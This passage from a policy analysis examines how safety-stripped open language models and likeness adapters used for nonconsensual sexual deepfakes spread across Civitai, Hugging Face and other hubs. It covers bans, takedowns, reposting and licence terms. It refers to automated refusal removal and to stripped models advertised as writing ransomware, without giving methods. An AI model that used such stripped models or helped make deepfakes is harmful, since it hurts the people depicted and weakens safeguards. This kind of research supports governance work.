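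Weidmann's argument about power depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Removing refusals from a weak model doesn't give the public what the leading companies have. When the gap is small, as it was between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview in building exploits, a stripped open model can give both ordinary people and criminals abilities that a company had reserved for selected partners. Whether that does more good than harm depends largely on whether defenders or attackers gain more from equal access, and so far there is very little evidence on this from actual use of stripped models.

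## Image adapters of real people

Adapters are a small part of what people share to change language models, but most of what they share for image generation. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 232,164 items that users had published on Civitai by January 2025 in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. About 94% were adapters and 4% were complete models. Tens of thousands of the adapters generate images of real people, mostly women, and Civitai banned all adapters of real people in May 2025. Hubs have tried harder to remove these adapters than any other kind of altered model, so the ban is the best available test of what removal achieves.

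An image model turns a written description into a picture. The best-known open-weight ones are Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, and Flux, released in August 2024. Without further training, these models are not very good at drawing a particular person. An adapter adds that person's likeness, and a user can combine it with any compatible model, including one made for pornography. The images this produces are deepfakes, which are realistic but artificial images of identifiable people. Making sexual deepfakes of people without their consent is often called nudification.

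### Counting the adapters

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), the main census, found almost 35,000 downloadable models that imitate identifiable people. Nearly all of them were on Civitai, where uploaders had tagged 34,439 models "Celebrity". Those models were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022, when the site opened, and the end of 2024. Four-fifths carried a LoRA tag.

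The team searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. Dropping models that few people downloaded left 15,349. The team then read the names and descriptions to decide which imitated a real person. About 2,080 did, and 96% of those depicted women. Fewer than 200 were on Hugging Face.

The 96% therefore describes only the models the team labelled by hand. Later papers sometimes apply it to all 35,000 models, which goes beyond the data, though probably not by much. Of the hundred most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two groups.

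Wagner and Cetinic reached a similar total with a different method. Civitai's records include a "person of interest" flag for models of real people, and 33,804 adapters had it in January 2025, about 15% of all adapters on the site. The researchers used three language models to identify the people depicted, and kept an answer only if at least two models agreed on the name and country. This gave 8,243 different people. Actors were the largest group, and adult performers came second among the women. The method can identify only people with a public record, so it misses private individuals.

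"Celebrity" is also a loose label. One person whose likeness appeared under that tag had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

Uploading was concentrated in the same way as the copying of language models. Of the 2,804 accounts that had shared at least one "Celebrity" model, about half had shared exactly one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Money does not seem to explain much of the uploading. Users could tip uploaders in Buzz, Civitai's own currency, but all the tips for these models came to about $1,500.

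### What the records show about intent

A model's name and tags show whom it imitates, but they are much weaker evidence of what its maker intended or how people used it. Only 77 of the 34,439 models were tagged "nude" and 46 were tagged "nsfw", while 4,998 were tagged "sexy". But Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders who wanted to keep a model on the site had good reason to avoid explicit tags. The rule covered the example images on a model's page but did not clearly forbid the model itself, so an adapter with innocent examples could stay up regardless of its purpose.

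The tag "sexy" may not reflect what a model produces, since uploaders may add popular tags to attract attention. Some descriptions were clearer. According to one, the maker had trained the model on explicit images, and it tended to produce more of them.

Hawkins and colleagues made no images with the models, for ethical reasons, so their study cannot show how many of the 14.9 million downloads led to sexual images. A user may have downloaded hundreds of adapters and never opened most of them, or made thousands of images with just one.

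Civitai let users offer Buzz to anyone who made a model or image to order, and these requests give a little more evidence of what people wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA, which the buyer and everyone else could then reuse. The requests included 323 for likenesses of real people, about nine in ten of them women. Only 24 of these were openly sexual, but an innocent-looking request, like an adapter's own page, reveals little about how the adapter will be used.

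### Civitai's ban

Civitai tightened its rules several times before it banned the adapters. After a news investigation, it stopped its own image generator from accepting prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The block did not affect people who downloaded an adapter and ran it on their own computers. In August 2024 the site prohibited paid requests for depictions of real people. Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests persisted, though they do not compare the numbers before and after the rule. Civitai also displayed a notice on some of these requests reminding users that only non-sexual images were allowed, but the notice was missing from 10 of the 24 openly sexual requests.

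Payment companies had more effect. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content in April 2025 under pressure from them. The site also stopped creators from earning money on likenesses of real people and made that material harder to find. On 20 May it announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* that its card processor was about to stop serving it despite these changes. The processor left a day early without warning, and users could no longer buy Buzz or memberships by card.

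The ban followed on 22 May. Civitai said in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image based on a real person, whether or not the person was famous or the content was sexual. This included fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford. The company called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to complete it within the week. It also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law against non-consensual intimate images that the president had signed that week.

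The payment explanation fits the timing and scope of the ban better than the legal one. Two months later, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned the distribution of tools for making sexual deepfakes, and such laws were never aimed at harmless images such as a picture of Indiana Jones. Civitai may well have expected stricter laws, but only the payment companies had set it a deadline. In its announcement, Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might allow some likeness models to return. It did not describe these models as wrong in themselves.

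In July, Tensor.Art, where many Civitai users had moved their models, also announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* attributes that decision to payment companies too. In October Civitai (2025) turned Civitai Green, its existing service for non-sexual content, into a separate site with its own currency and card payments. The ban did not simply restore card payments to the main site, which Civitai kept for users who wanted fewer restrictions.

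### Where the adapters went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which drew on Wagner and Cetinic's records. The figure is plausible. Hawkins and colleagues had found 34,439 such models at the end of 2024, when uploaders were adding almost 2,400 a month. At that rate, the total would have reached about 46,000 five months later.

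By July 2025, users had reposted more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. They had begun organising an archive in May, when Civitai first signalled changes, and worked faster after the ban. Civitai had said uploaders would keep access to their models for a short time before deletion. This was fair to people with harmless work to save, but it also gave archivists time to copy the other models.

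The reposted models had names such as "Test model", and a separate website recorded what each one was. A moderator who searched Hugging Face for celebrities' names would have missed them, and so would the search that Hawkins and colleagues had used a few months earlier. The reporter found them by looking up the deleted models in the archive, partly through their fingerprints, codes calculated from a file's contents. Hugging Face could in principle use fingerprints to block exact copies, but even a slight change to a file changes its fingerprint.

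About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared in one place within two months. This is a minimum, because the count leaves out Tensor.Art, private groups and copies on people's own computers, so it doesn't show how many of the other 45,000 were lost. Archivists probably started with the most popular models, so that tenth could represent a much larger share of earlier downloads.

### What Hugging Face removed

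Hugging Face's rules were less clear about likenesses than about sexual content. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, and conclude that all the models they found on the site probably broke it. 404 Media read the policy in July 2025 and found nothing that explicitly prohibited models of real people. Both report that the site banned sexual content made without consent.

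Later that month Transformer, an online publication about AI, examined the reposted models and found that a few accounts had uploaded most of them. Some of the models had file names that openly described pornographic images of named women. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* also reports a model made for sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance, which had been on the site for almost five months. It must have been uploaded before Civitai's ban, so the ban does not explain all of the material on Hugging Face. After Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links, the company removed some of the models but left others, and did not close the most active accounts. A spokesperson asked people to report anything that broke the rules.

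A year later, most of those accounts still existed, though some or all of their content was gone. But in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described another user with more than a dozen LoRAs explicitly for making nude images of political figures, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. None of the files had an age check.

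In response to press reports, the company mostly deleted the files journalists had listed, and similar ones remained or appeared elsewhere on the site. This approach relies on outsiders to find the files and favours people well known enough for a reporter to notice.

### Whether fewer people used them

No published study has measured how many sexual deepfakes people made before and after the ban. The closest evidence comes from a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make such images. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected the board's threads from late January to early March 2026, eight to nine months after the ban, and identified 24,105 sexual images and videos of real people.

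Adapters of celebrities were still easy to get. The board's users had posted links to 1,451 models that their makers described as sexual, including 864 LoRAs of particular people. Nearly all of the 1,451 were available through one site that archives models other hubs have removed. The original hub had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them. Cui and colleagues do not say how many of those deletions Civitai's ban caused.

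People were probably using these adapters as well as collecting them. A detection service attributed 36% of the wholly artificial celebrity images to SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, compared with 18% of the images of other people. SDXL was also the most common base model for shared adapters. This evidence is indirect, because the service can identify the underlying model only by its typical traces, but it suggests that the ban did not end the practice.

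The board also shows that a ban on likeness adapters could not protect everyone. About 56% of the images and videos depicted people who were not celebrities, and the share was higher for videos. Newer tools can start from an ordinary photograph, so a student could make an image of a classmate without anyone first making or sharing an adapter of her.

Cui and colleagues contrast their 56% with less than 5% in earlier research and describe a shift towards private victims. Some of the difference arises because the earlier figure comes from a marketplace that allowed only celebrities, while the 4chan board accepts requests for anyone. The classifier that separated celebrities from other people also agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, and a little-known influencer could easily count as private. The number of private victims is not small despite these problems, but the data are not enough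 to measure how fast it grew.

Hugging Face also hosts image editors that visitors can run in a browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (July 2026), a report by AI Forensics, a group that investigates online platforms, tested the models behind the most prominent editors on an artificial picture of a person. Seven of the nine models removed the person's clothes after a single plain request. AI Forensics also ran its own editors to see what visitors asked for. It found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. Only 3% of the editors it audited showed any sign of checking the images they produced.

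The ban probably reduced casual use of likeness adapters. Civitai had offered a searchable catalogue with example pictures, and without it, adapters are harder to find, especially for people who do not know about the archives. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to hamper the making of such images, "at least temporarily". That expectation is reasonable for celebrity adapters. However, easier tools for making sexual deepfakes were spreading at the same time, so any reduction in sexual deepfakes as a whole may have been small or short-lived.

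### Why language models are a harder case

An adapter of a real person is easier to recognise than a language model that has lost its safety training. It usually has the person's name on it and example pictures that a moderator can check in seconds. Uploaders can hide the name, as they did on Hugging Face, and a moderator will not recognise a private person's face, but one test image may still be enough to show that the adapter imitates somebody. To check a language model, someone has to send it many requests and judge the answers, and there is no visible reason to do this if the model isn't labelled "uncensored".

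Removing only some of the files also achieves more for image adapters than for safety-stripped language models. Each likeness adapter serves users who want images of one particular person, so deleting the last public copy gives that person some protection even if thousands of other adapters remain. Safety-stripped language models are largely interchangeable, so a hub could delete 90% of them and still leave users with hundreds that answer the same requests.

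The case for removal is also stronger for adapters of real people than for language models stripped of safety training. Few people will defend sexual images that their subject never agreed to, while a stripped language model may help a security tester or a novelist, and its harm depends on what each user asks. However, a blanket ban on likenesses also catches satire, and the models that Civitai deleted included two of Vladimir Putin.

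Payment companies acted against Civitai because of the sexual content it carried, and the site relied on card payments from its users. Card processors have no obvious reason to object to a free text model that no longer refuses requests, and there is often no payment for them to withhold.

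## What moderation by model hubs has achieved

Hugging Face had no content policy that covered GPT-4chan when the model appeared in 2022, but introduced one the following year. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, the company emphasised consent, both to what users see on the site and to how other people represent them. That principle gives a clear answer about sexual images of a real person but much less guidance about a language model that no longer refuses requests, because uploading one doesn't override any particular person's consent.

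### What Hugging Face's policy bans

Hugging Face's current content policy is dated 10 April 2025. The *Hugging Face Content Policy* page on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks websites' terms, shows no later change up to 21 October 2026. The policy bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal. It also bans deceptive content, and 404 Media quotes the policy's examples, which include disinformation, phishing and scams.

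Two clauses quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* matter most for safety-stripped language models. They ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The company says it will act on violations immediately.

Neither clause mentions removing a model's safety training. Lin and colleagues treat uploading an uncensored model as a breach of the policy. Stokel-Walker reads the policy more narrowly, pointing out that a person who strips a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for attacks. A stripped model will usually write malicious code on request, but its maker may have wanted it for fiction. The narrower reading fits the word "designed" better, and it is consistent with the company leaving thousands of openly labelled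 models online.

Another clause is potentially much broader. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this as a duty on Australian users. The clause covers what a model could produce, whatever its maker intended, so the maker of a model that refuses almost nothing would struggle to comply. There seems to be no public case of Hugging Face using the clause against a language model.

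Hugging Face can also moderate types of content outside its listed categories, under a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*. It therefore would not need to rewrite its policy to restrict models whose safety training has been removed.

### How reports work

Hugging Face does not screen uncensored models before publication and acts only when users report them, according to Lin and colleagues. To report a model, a user chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and describes the problem. The site then opens a public discussion on the model's page, as Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains. Reports about comments go to the moderation team instead.

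A public discussion lets the uploader answer and others add evidence, as happened with GPT-4chan. It may also discourage people from reporting a model if they don't want to accuse an uploader in public. And it warns anyone who follows the model that it may soon be removed, which gives them time to save a copy.

After reviewing a report, Hugging Face staff can ask the uploader for changes, "unrank" the model, add a warning label, restrict interactions, disable access or close the account. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes this list and notes that the policy sets no deadline for resolving complaints about such decisions. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes its general approach as weighing the tensions in each context. This leaves room for judgement but makes decisions hard for uploaders to predict.

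### Labels and gates

The warning label is called "Not-For-All-Audiences". Visitors to a labelled page see a notice that it may contain harmful or sensitive information, and click a button to continue.

Lin and colleagues found the "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag on 16.52% of the models in their census, or about 1,900, and took it as a sign that Hugging Face was enforcing its rules. But uploaders can add the tag to their own models, and the count doesn't separate those cases from ones where staff asked for it. Staff do sometimes ask. In *Add "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag*, a Hugging Face employee proposed it for another user's repository.

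Many uploaders had an obvious reason to add the label voluntarily, since 3,446 models in the same census had descriptions or tags that pointed to sexual role-play. The number of labelled models is therefore weak evidence of enforcement. It is fairly good evidence that labelling is patchy, because even if every labelled model were among those, more than 1,500 of the 3,446 would have no label.

Gating can be a bigger obstacle, depending on what the gate requires. Users must accept conditions before they can download one stripped version of GLM-5.3 that Stokel-Walker found. Its maker claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Somebody planning a crime can accept conditions as easily as anyone else, so this kind of gate mostly deters casual or curious users. Checking identity or professional need would exclude more people, but someone would have to do the checking, and an uploader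 who wants a model to spread has little reason to.

### GitHub, Ollama and ModelScope

GitHub has a more specific rule about AI than Hugging Face does. It prohibits projects that promote, support or "suggest in any way" the use of language models or other synthetic media tools to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people who haven't consented. GitHub decides whether a project breaks the rule by looking at the project's context, including how its makers configured and marketed it.

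This rule applies whether or not anyone removed a model's safety training, so it covers some ideological models that a search for missing refusals would overlook. It is still difficult to apply in some cases. For example, HitlerGPT's developers published it on GitHub as a toy and said they did not support Nazism, and GitHub would have to weigh such context against the model's output.

The rule does not mention hacking, although GitHub's other rules may cover it. Garcia and colleagues classed 411 applications on the site as explicitly malicious, including nine dedicated to generating malware. A few of the projects were named for their purpose, so a moderator would not have needed to test them.

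Ollama matters more for stripped language models, because 30% of the applications that Garcia and colleagues found use the stripped family in its catalogue. If Ollama removed that family, any copies elsewhere would remain, but developers would have to find another source and change their instructions.

Sokhansanj noted that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, Alibaba's hub. Yet Lin and colleagues traced 1,670 models from their census to the site. Some may be ordinary base models, which their definition includes, so the number may overstate how many had their safety training removed. It still suggests that state regulation had not kept such models off the site by mid-2025.

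### What Hugging Face has removed

The clearest recent removal of a language model stripped of its refusals was in early October 2026, when Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3. The model's name advertised that its developer had removed its refusals for offensive cyber work. Stokel-Walker, who reported the removal in November, found that the same developer still had several other models on the site described as "unrestricted" or "abliterated", including another version of GLM-5.3.

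Other developers' models with similar advertising also remained available. One page described a version of GLM-5.3 as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers said it had generated working ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes in their tests. If that claim is true, this version seems to break the rule on malicious code at least as plainly as the model Hugging Face removed. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had treated the models differently.

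A system that relies on reports could easily produce this result, because someone may have reported the first model and nobody the others. Or staff may object mainly to open advertising, in which case a developer can upload the same weights again under a milder name. Neither explanation would mean that the remaining models are safer.

Hugging Face acts more consistently when a model's files contain malware. In late November a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public models on the site and found five that carried a hidden Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of a computer. Users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times before the site disabled them, as Faisal reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). Two had been on the site for less than a week, and their uploader had advertised both as "uncensored", presumably to attract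 people looking for such models. A copy of one of the five was still available on Ollama.

The trojan was easier to moderate than a model that has lost its safety training. A scanner can find a known type of malicious program without running the model, and almost nobody will argue for keeping the program. Someone has to run a model and judge its answers to establish that its safety training is gone, and then decide whether that is a reason to remove it.

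The testing would be practical. Garcia and colleagues' search found 17,727 candidate repositories. Lin and colleagues assumed that installing a model takes at least ten minutes. At that minimum, a hundred machines could install all the candidates in about 30 hours. Sending each model a few dozen requests would take longer, but a company of Hugging Face's size could afford it. In August AI Forensics showed that the same approach works for image applications. Its prototype automatically found applications on Hugging Face that could make sexual images of people without their consent. Hugging Face has no rule for what to do with the results of such tests on language models.

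### Nvidia's agreement to buy the company

Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face could change who writes that rule. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised in September that the site would remain open to models "from every model builder". He said Nvidia could help in areas including safety and model evaluation, but did not mention the content policy. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, asks whether Hugging Face's own team will keep control of the policy.

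Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department is examining whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, as Stan reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). ConductAtlas recorded no change to the content policy in the seven weeks after the announcement, so there is no sign yet that the agreement has made moderation stricter or looser. The October removal took place under rules that were already a year and a half old.

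### The arithmetic of removal

Removing more of the original stripped models would leave their compressed copies in place, because the copies are on other people's accounts. Garcia and colleagues counted 8,164 such copies of 3,471 originals in their census, or about 2.4 each. If an original with the average number of copies were deleted, about 70% of the repositories offering that model would remain.

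The table applies the same reasoning to the whole census of 12,182 originals, copies and merges.

| What the hub deletes | Repositories deleted | Share of the census | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All originals | 3,471 | 28% | 8,164 copies, 547 merges |
| All copies by the three largest redistributors | 4,205 | 35% | 3,471 originals, 3,959 copies, 547 merges |
| All copies | 8,164 | 67% | 3,471 originals, 547 merges |

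Deleting the originals would somewhat hinder people who want to merge or retrain a model, since they usually prefer the uncompressed version. But it would make little difference to most users, because compressed copies comply with harmful requests about as often as the originals.

The number of copies also varies widely between originals. One producer's 192 originals account for about 1,800 of the copies. Without that producer, the average falls to 1.9 copies per original, and many models must have none. Deletion can therefore remove an obscure model from the site completely, but it achieves very little against a popular one.

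Garcia and colleagues describe redistributors as the bottleneck in the supply. Acting against three redistributor accounts would remove more repositories than acting against over a thousand producers. But the originals would remain, and other people could compress them again with a partly automated process like the largest redistributor's.

Closing these accounts would also remove harmless models. The third largest account belongs to a student and has about 70 other models for every stripped one. Garcia and colleagues report that 80% of the largest redistributor's models are stripped, so closing that account would remove a much smaller proportion of harmless models. The 80% figure may be unreliable, because they give the student's share as 6% when their own counts imply 1.4%. A hub could avoid the problem by deleting only the stripped models.

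If Hugging Face deleted all 3,471 models in the census, producers could replace them in just over ten months at the early 2026 rate of about 338 new models a month. They would probably not keep up that rate if the site kept deleting their work, because some would stop and others would publish elsewhere.

Sokhansanj found that a small share of accounts receives most of the downloads, so counting repositories may also understate what moderators could achieve. Deleting those accounts' models would interrupt far more downloads than deleting the same number of models at random. The interruption might be short, though, if users could quickly find similar models by searching.

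### The account that disappeared

The account of one of the three largest redistributors disappeared from Hugging Face, along with all 936 of its stripped copies, after Garcia and colleagues had collected their data. They do not say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account, so the case can't be counted as enforcement.

The 936 lost copies were about 11% of all the copies. If nobody replaced them, the average fell from 2.4 copies for each original to 2.1. Garcia and colleagues say that further copies of the 936 survive elsewhere, but they give no count. That is plausible for popular models, which several redistributors tend to compress. For other models, this account may have made the only copy. Checking which originals still had a working copy a month later would have shown how much redundancy the supply has.

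### Spread to other platforms

Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models in their census, about 3,800, had spread to five other platforms. Deleting a model from Hugging Face doesn't remove these copies. Platforms that import from Hugging Face take in stripped models along with the rest, even without seeking them out.

The researchers did not find the other 67% of the models on those five platforms. Some will be on sites that the team did not check or on private computers, but many may not have been publicly available anywhere else. Moving most of the models to another site would therefore take some effort.

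Rebuilding a collection of stripped language models outside Hugging Face would take more effort than rebuilding Civitai's collection of image adapters, which volunteers partly did on Hugging Face within two months. Adapters are small files, while the compressed language models in the November malware scan averaged about 11 gigabytes per repository. At that size, Garcia and colleagues' 8,164 copies would fill roughly 92 terabytes. A few enthusiasts could afford the disks, but serving millions of downloads would cost much more, and Hugging Face currently pays for that, as it does for other models. The Civitai archivists also had another large free hub to move to, and people who stored language models on Hugging Face might not find one as convenient.

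### The case for stricter hosting

Ollama's popularity among developers who build with these models suggests that convenience matters a great deal to them. If they choose whatever is easiest to install, making models stripped of their safety training harder to install should reduce their use, even if determined people can still get them.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering the result to everyone. He told Stokel-Walker that the models' availability was "not altogether helpful" and that somebody may need to discuss it with Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues go further and call for hubs to act before anyone complains.

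The gap Woodward describes has narrowed since a free tool automated the removal of refusals. But doing this still requires a computer that can process the model, and the largest models need expensive hardware. Stricter hosting rules would probably make the most difference for those models, because someone who could rent a machine to run a version of GLM-5.3 with refusals removed might not want to spend the extra money and time to make one.

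Catherine Flick, a professor who studies ethics and games technology, also doubts that the benefits of stripped models outweigh their risks. Flick objects that nobody can control a model after its release, according to 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Chinese-language summary of Stokel-Walker's article. This is a reason for a hub to decide whether to host a model before publishing it, since taking it down weeks later doesn't affect copies already downloaded. The objection also applies to the original developer's release, because anyone with the ordinary weights can remove their safety training.

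### The case against it

Weidmann, who developed the automated tool, thinks critics misunderstand what removing refusals does. "It turns a model into an answering machine," Weidmann told Stokel-Walker. On this view the user is responsible for the question, and a hub has no more reason to remove the model than to remove any other general tool.

According to 何, Weidmann also says that most demand for stripped models comes from legitimate research. The available evidence doesn't establish this. About 30% of the models in Lin and colleagues' census advertise sexual role-play, and general chatbots are the largest group of applications on GitHub. Neither finding measures who downloads the models, so researchers could be a larger group than these findings suggest.

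The weaker claim, that some researchers need unrestricted models, is easier to defend. Woodward acknowledges that security professionals can use them to investigate vulnerabilities. Researchers could make their own, but that would take time and make it harder for others to repeat an experiment on exactly the same weights. Restricting the accounts that redistribute models would affect businesses as well as hobbyists. Garcia and colleagues found 73 copies of a model that one company had commissioned, made by the same redistributors who copy hobbyists' work.

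Removing stripped models could also make them harder to track. Every census of them has relied on Hugging Face's public names, tags, family trees and download counts. If uploaders moved to private groups, or stayed but stopped describing their models honestly, researchers would know less about how many exist. A policy that punishes the word "uncensored" gives uploaders a reason to drop it. Civitai's users did something similar when they reposted adapters under names such as "Test model".

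Andrew Arditi, whose research with colleagues led to refusal-direction removal, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He said he would like researchers to study ways to customise a model without removing all its safeguards, as a middle course between models that the developer fully controls and models with almost no restrictions. A version that discussed Tiananmen Square or wrote violent fiction but still refused to help with fraud would satisfy many users who now download one with all its safeguards removed. It would not satisfy a security tester who needs the same answers as a criminal, and it would be harder to make than a model that stops refusing altogether.

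For hosting, gating is the nearest equivalent to Arditi's middle course. Hugging Face could leave stripped models on the site but require users to show who they are and explain why they need one. That would keep the research available and preserve the records that censuses depend on. It would work only if the company also gated the copies, since users could otherwise download an ungated copy from a redistributor's account.

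### Evidence that would settle the argument

Hugging Face could use its download logs to test the argument that removing stripped models only relocates them. It could remove or gate one such model and all its known copies, then record how soon new copies appeared and how many people downloaded them. Removal would have reduced the supply if downloads stayed low for several months without a similar rise on Ollama, ModelScope and other sites. A recovery within weeks would mean that the supply had only moved.

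Because stripped models are so interchangeable, if the company gated a random half of them, users could switch to the other half, and the gates would look more effective than they were. It would be better to choose several base models at random, gate every stripped version of those, and count downloads across the whole site as well as for the gated models.

Download counts don't measure how much harm a gate prevents. To measure that, investigators who find a model stripped of its safety training on a suspect's computer would have to record where it came from and whether the suspect could have made it. A few dozen such cases would reveal whether criminals mostly use ready-made copies, as Woodward fears, or make their own. How much gates hinder research is easier to measure, because Hugging Face could publish how many people applied for access to gated models, how long they waited and how many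 it turned away.

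## What licences and laws have achieved

Developers publish open-weight models under licences that set conditions for copying and changing the weights. A developer could therefore object to a version with its safety training removed, even if the hub's own rules allow it.

### Permissive and use-restricted licences

Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences written for ordinary software. They let anyone use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose, as long as copies keep the licence text and copyright notice. Neither has terms about refusals or harmful uses. Someone who removes the safety training from an Apache-licensed model and uploads the result breaks no term if the notices are in place.

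Use-restricted licences forbid named uses. Meta's Llama licences do this through a separate use policy, as do Google's terms for Gemma models before Gemma 4. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which researchers proposed in 2022, list the forbidden uses in the licence itself. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used one called OpenRAIL.

| Licence | Forbidden uses | Removing safeguards | What sharers of a derivative must include |
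|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, MIT | None | Allowed | Licence text and copyright notice |
| Llama 4 | A long list, including malicious code and military uses | Forbidden | The licence, a notice, and a name that starts with "Llama" |
| Gemma before version 4 | Illegal or malicious activity, sexual chatbots and others | Bars attempts to get around safety filters | The terms, a notice, and the same restrictions as a binding condition |
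| OpenRAIL | Varies by model; examples are surveillance and medical decisions | Usually not mentioned | The use restrictions |

Llama 4 has the clearest rule against removing safeguards. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* makes the use policy part of the licence. The policy, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". On a plain reading, anyone who removes Llama 4's refusals breaches the licence, even for fiction or research.

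Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* apply to the listed models "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", which is meant to include compressed copies downloaded from a stranger. They also cover models trained on Gemma's output to perform like Gemma. If a user breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has a similar clause. Google also reserves the right to restrict use remotely, which could work for a hosted service but not for a file on a private computer.

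Licence terms may not bind people who never accepted them. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which are produced by an automated process. If it doesn't, developers have to rely on contract law, and these people can argue that they never entered a contract. Many users of models with the safety training removed could make that argument. Sokhansanj notes in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that copies on other people's accounts often don't require the login that the original developer asks for.

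Some of the forbidden uses are also controversial. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites an argument by Klyman that a developer can justify such rules only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if people strongly agree that the conduct is wrong. A ban on making child abuse material easily passes this test. Google's ban on sexual chatbots is harder to defend, because such chatbots are legal for adults in many countries.

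### New models with fewer conditions

Models with use-restricted licences seemed to be growing more popular in late 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models under open licences made up a shrinking share of Hugging Face downloads, mainly because they were losing share to models with acceptable-use policies.

Google and Meta have since released new models without such policies in the licence. Gemma 4, released in spring 2026, is the first Gemma under Apache 2.0, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026). In its main launch post, also called *Gemma 4*, Google said it was responding to feedback and wanted to support developers "without restrictive barriers". Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model, under the same licence in August.

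Other large developers had already chosen permissive licences. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, and Alibaba did the same with its Qwen3 models. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, so Perplexity needed no permission to make R1-1776. The older Llama and Gemma models keep their restrictions, but people who remove safety training from many of the newer models have almost no licence terms to break.

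By choosing Apache 2.0, the companies gave up a useful ground for requesting takedowns. A licence clause against removing safeguards lets a developer ask a hub to take down any model that breaches it, without having to show that anyone used the model for harm.

### How terms disappear from copies

People who share models often ignore even the simple conditions of permissive licences. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 popular Hugging Face models labelled as permissive. About 96% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the GitHub applications in the same study, 74.2% had both. Programmers evidently know how to meet these conditions, but few do so when they publish models.

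Use restrictions tend to disappear when people modify a model. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models and found that the licence differed in 14.98%, or about 48,000 pairs. Most of the changes they mapped loosened the terms. For example, people who replaced Gemma's terms most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT. Doing so probably breaks Google's terms, which require anyone who shares a Gemma derivative to pass on the restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal action.

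These figures show that the licence on a derivative's page doesn't reliably reflect the terms its maker agreed to. They cover modified models of all kinds, most of them harmless, so they don't show how often people who remove safety training also change the licence. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) also found that licence conflicts between models and their base models mostly involve permissive licences and AI-specific ones.

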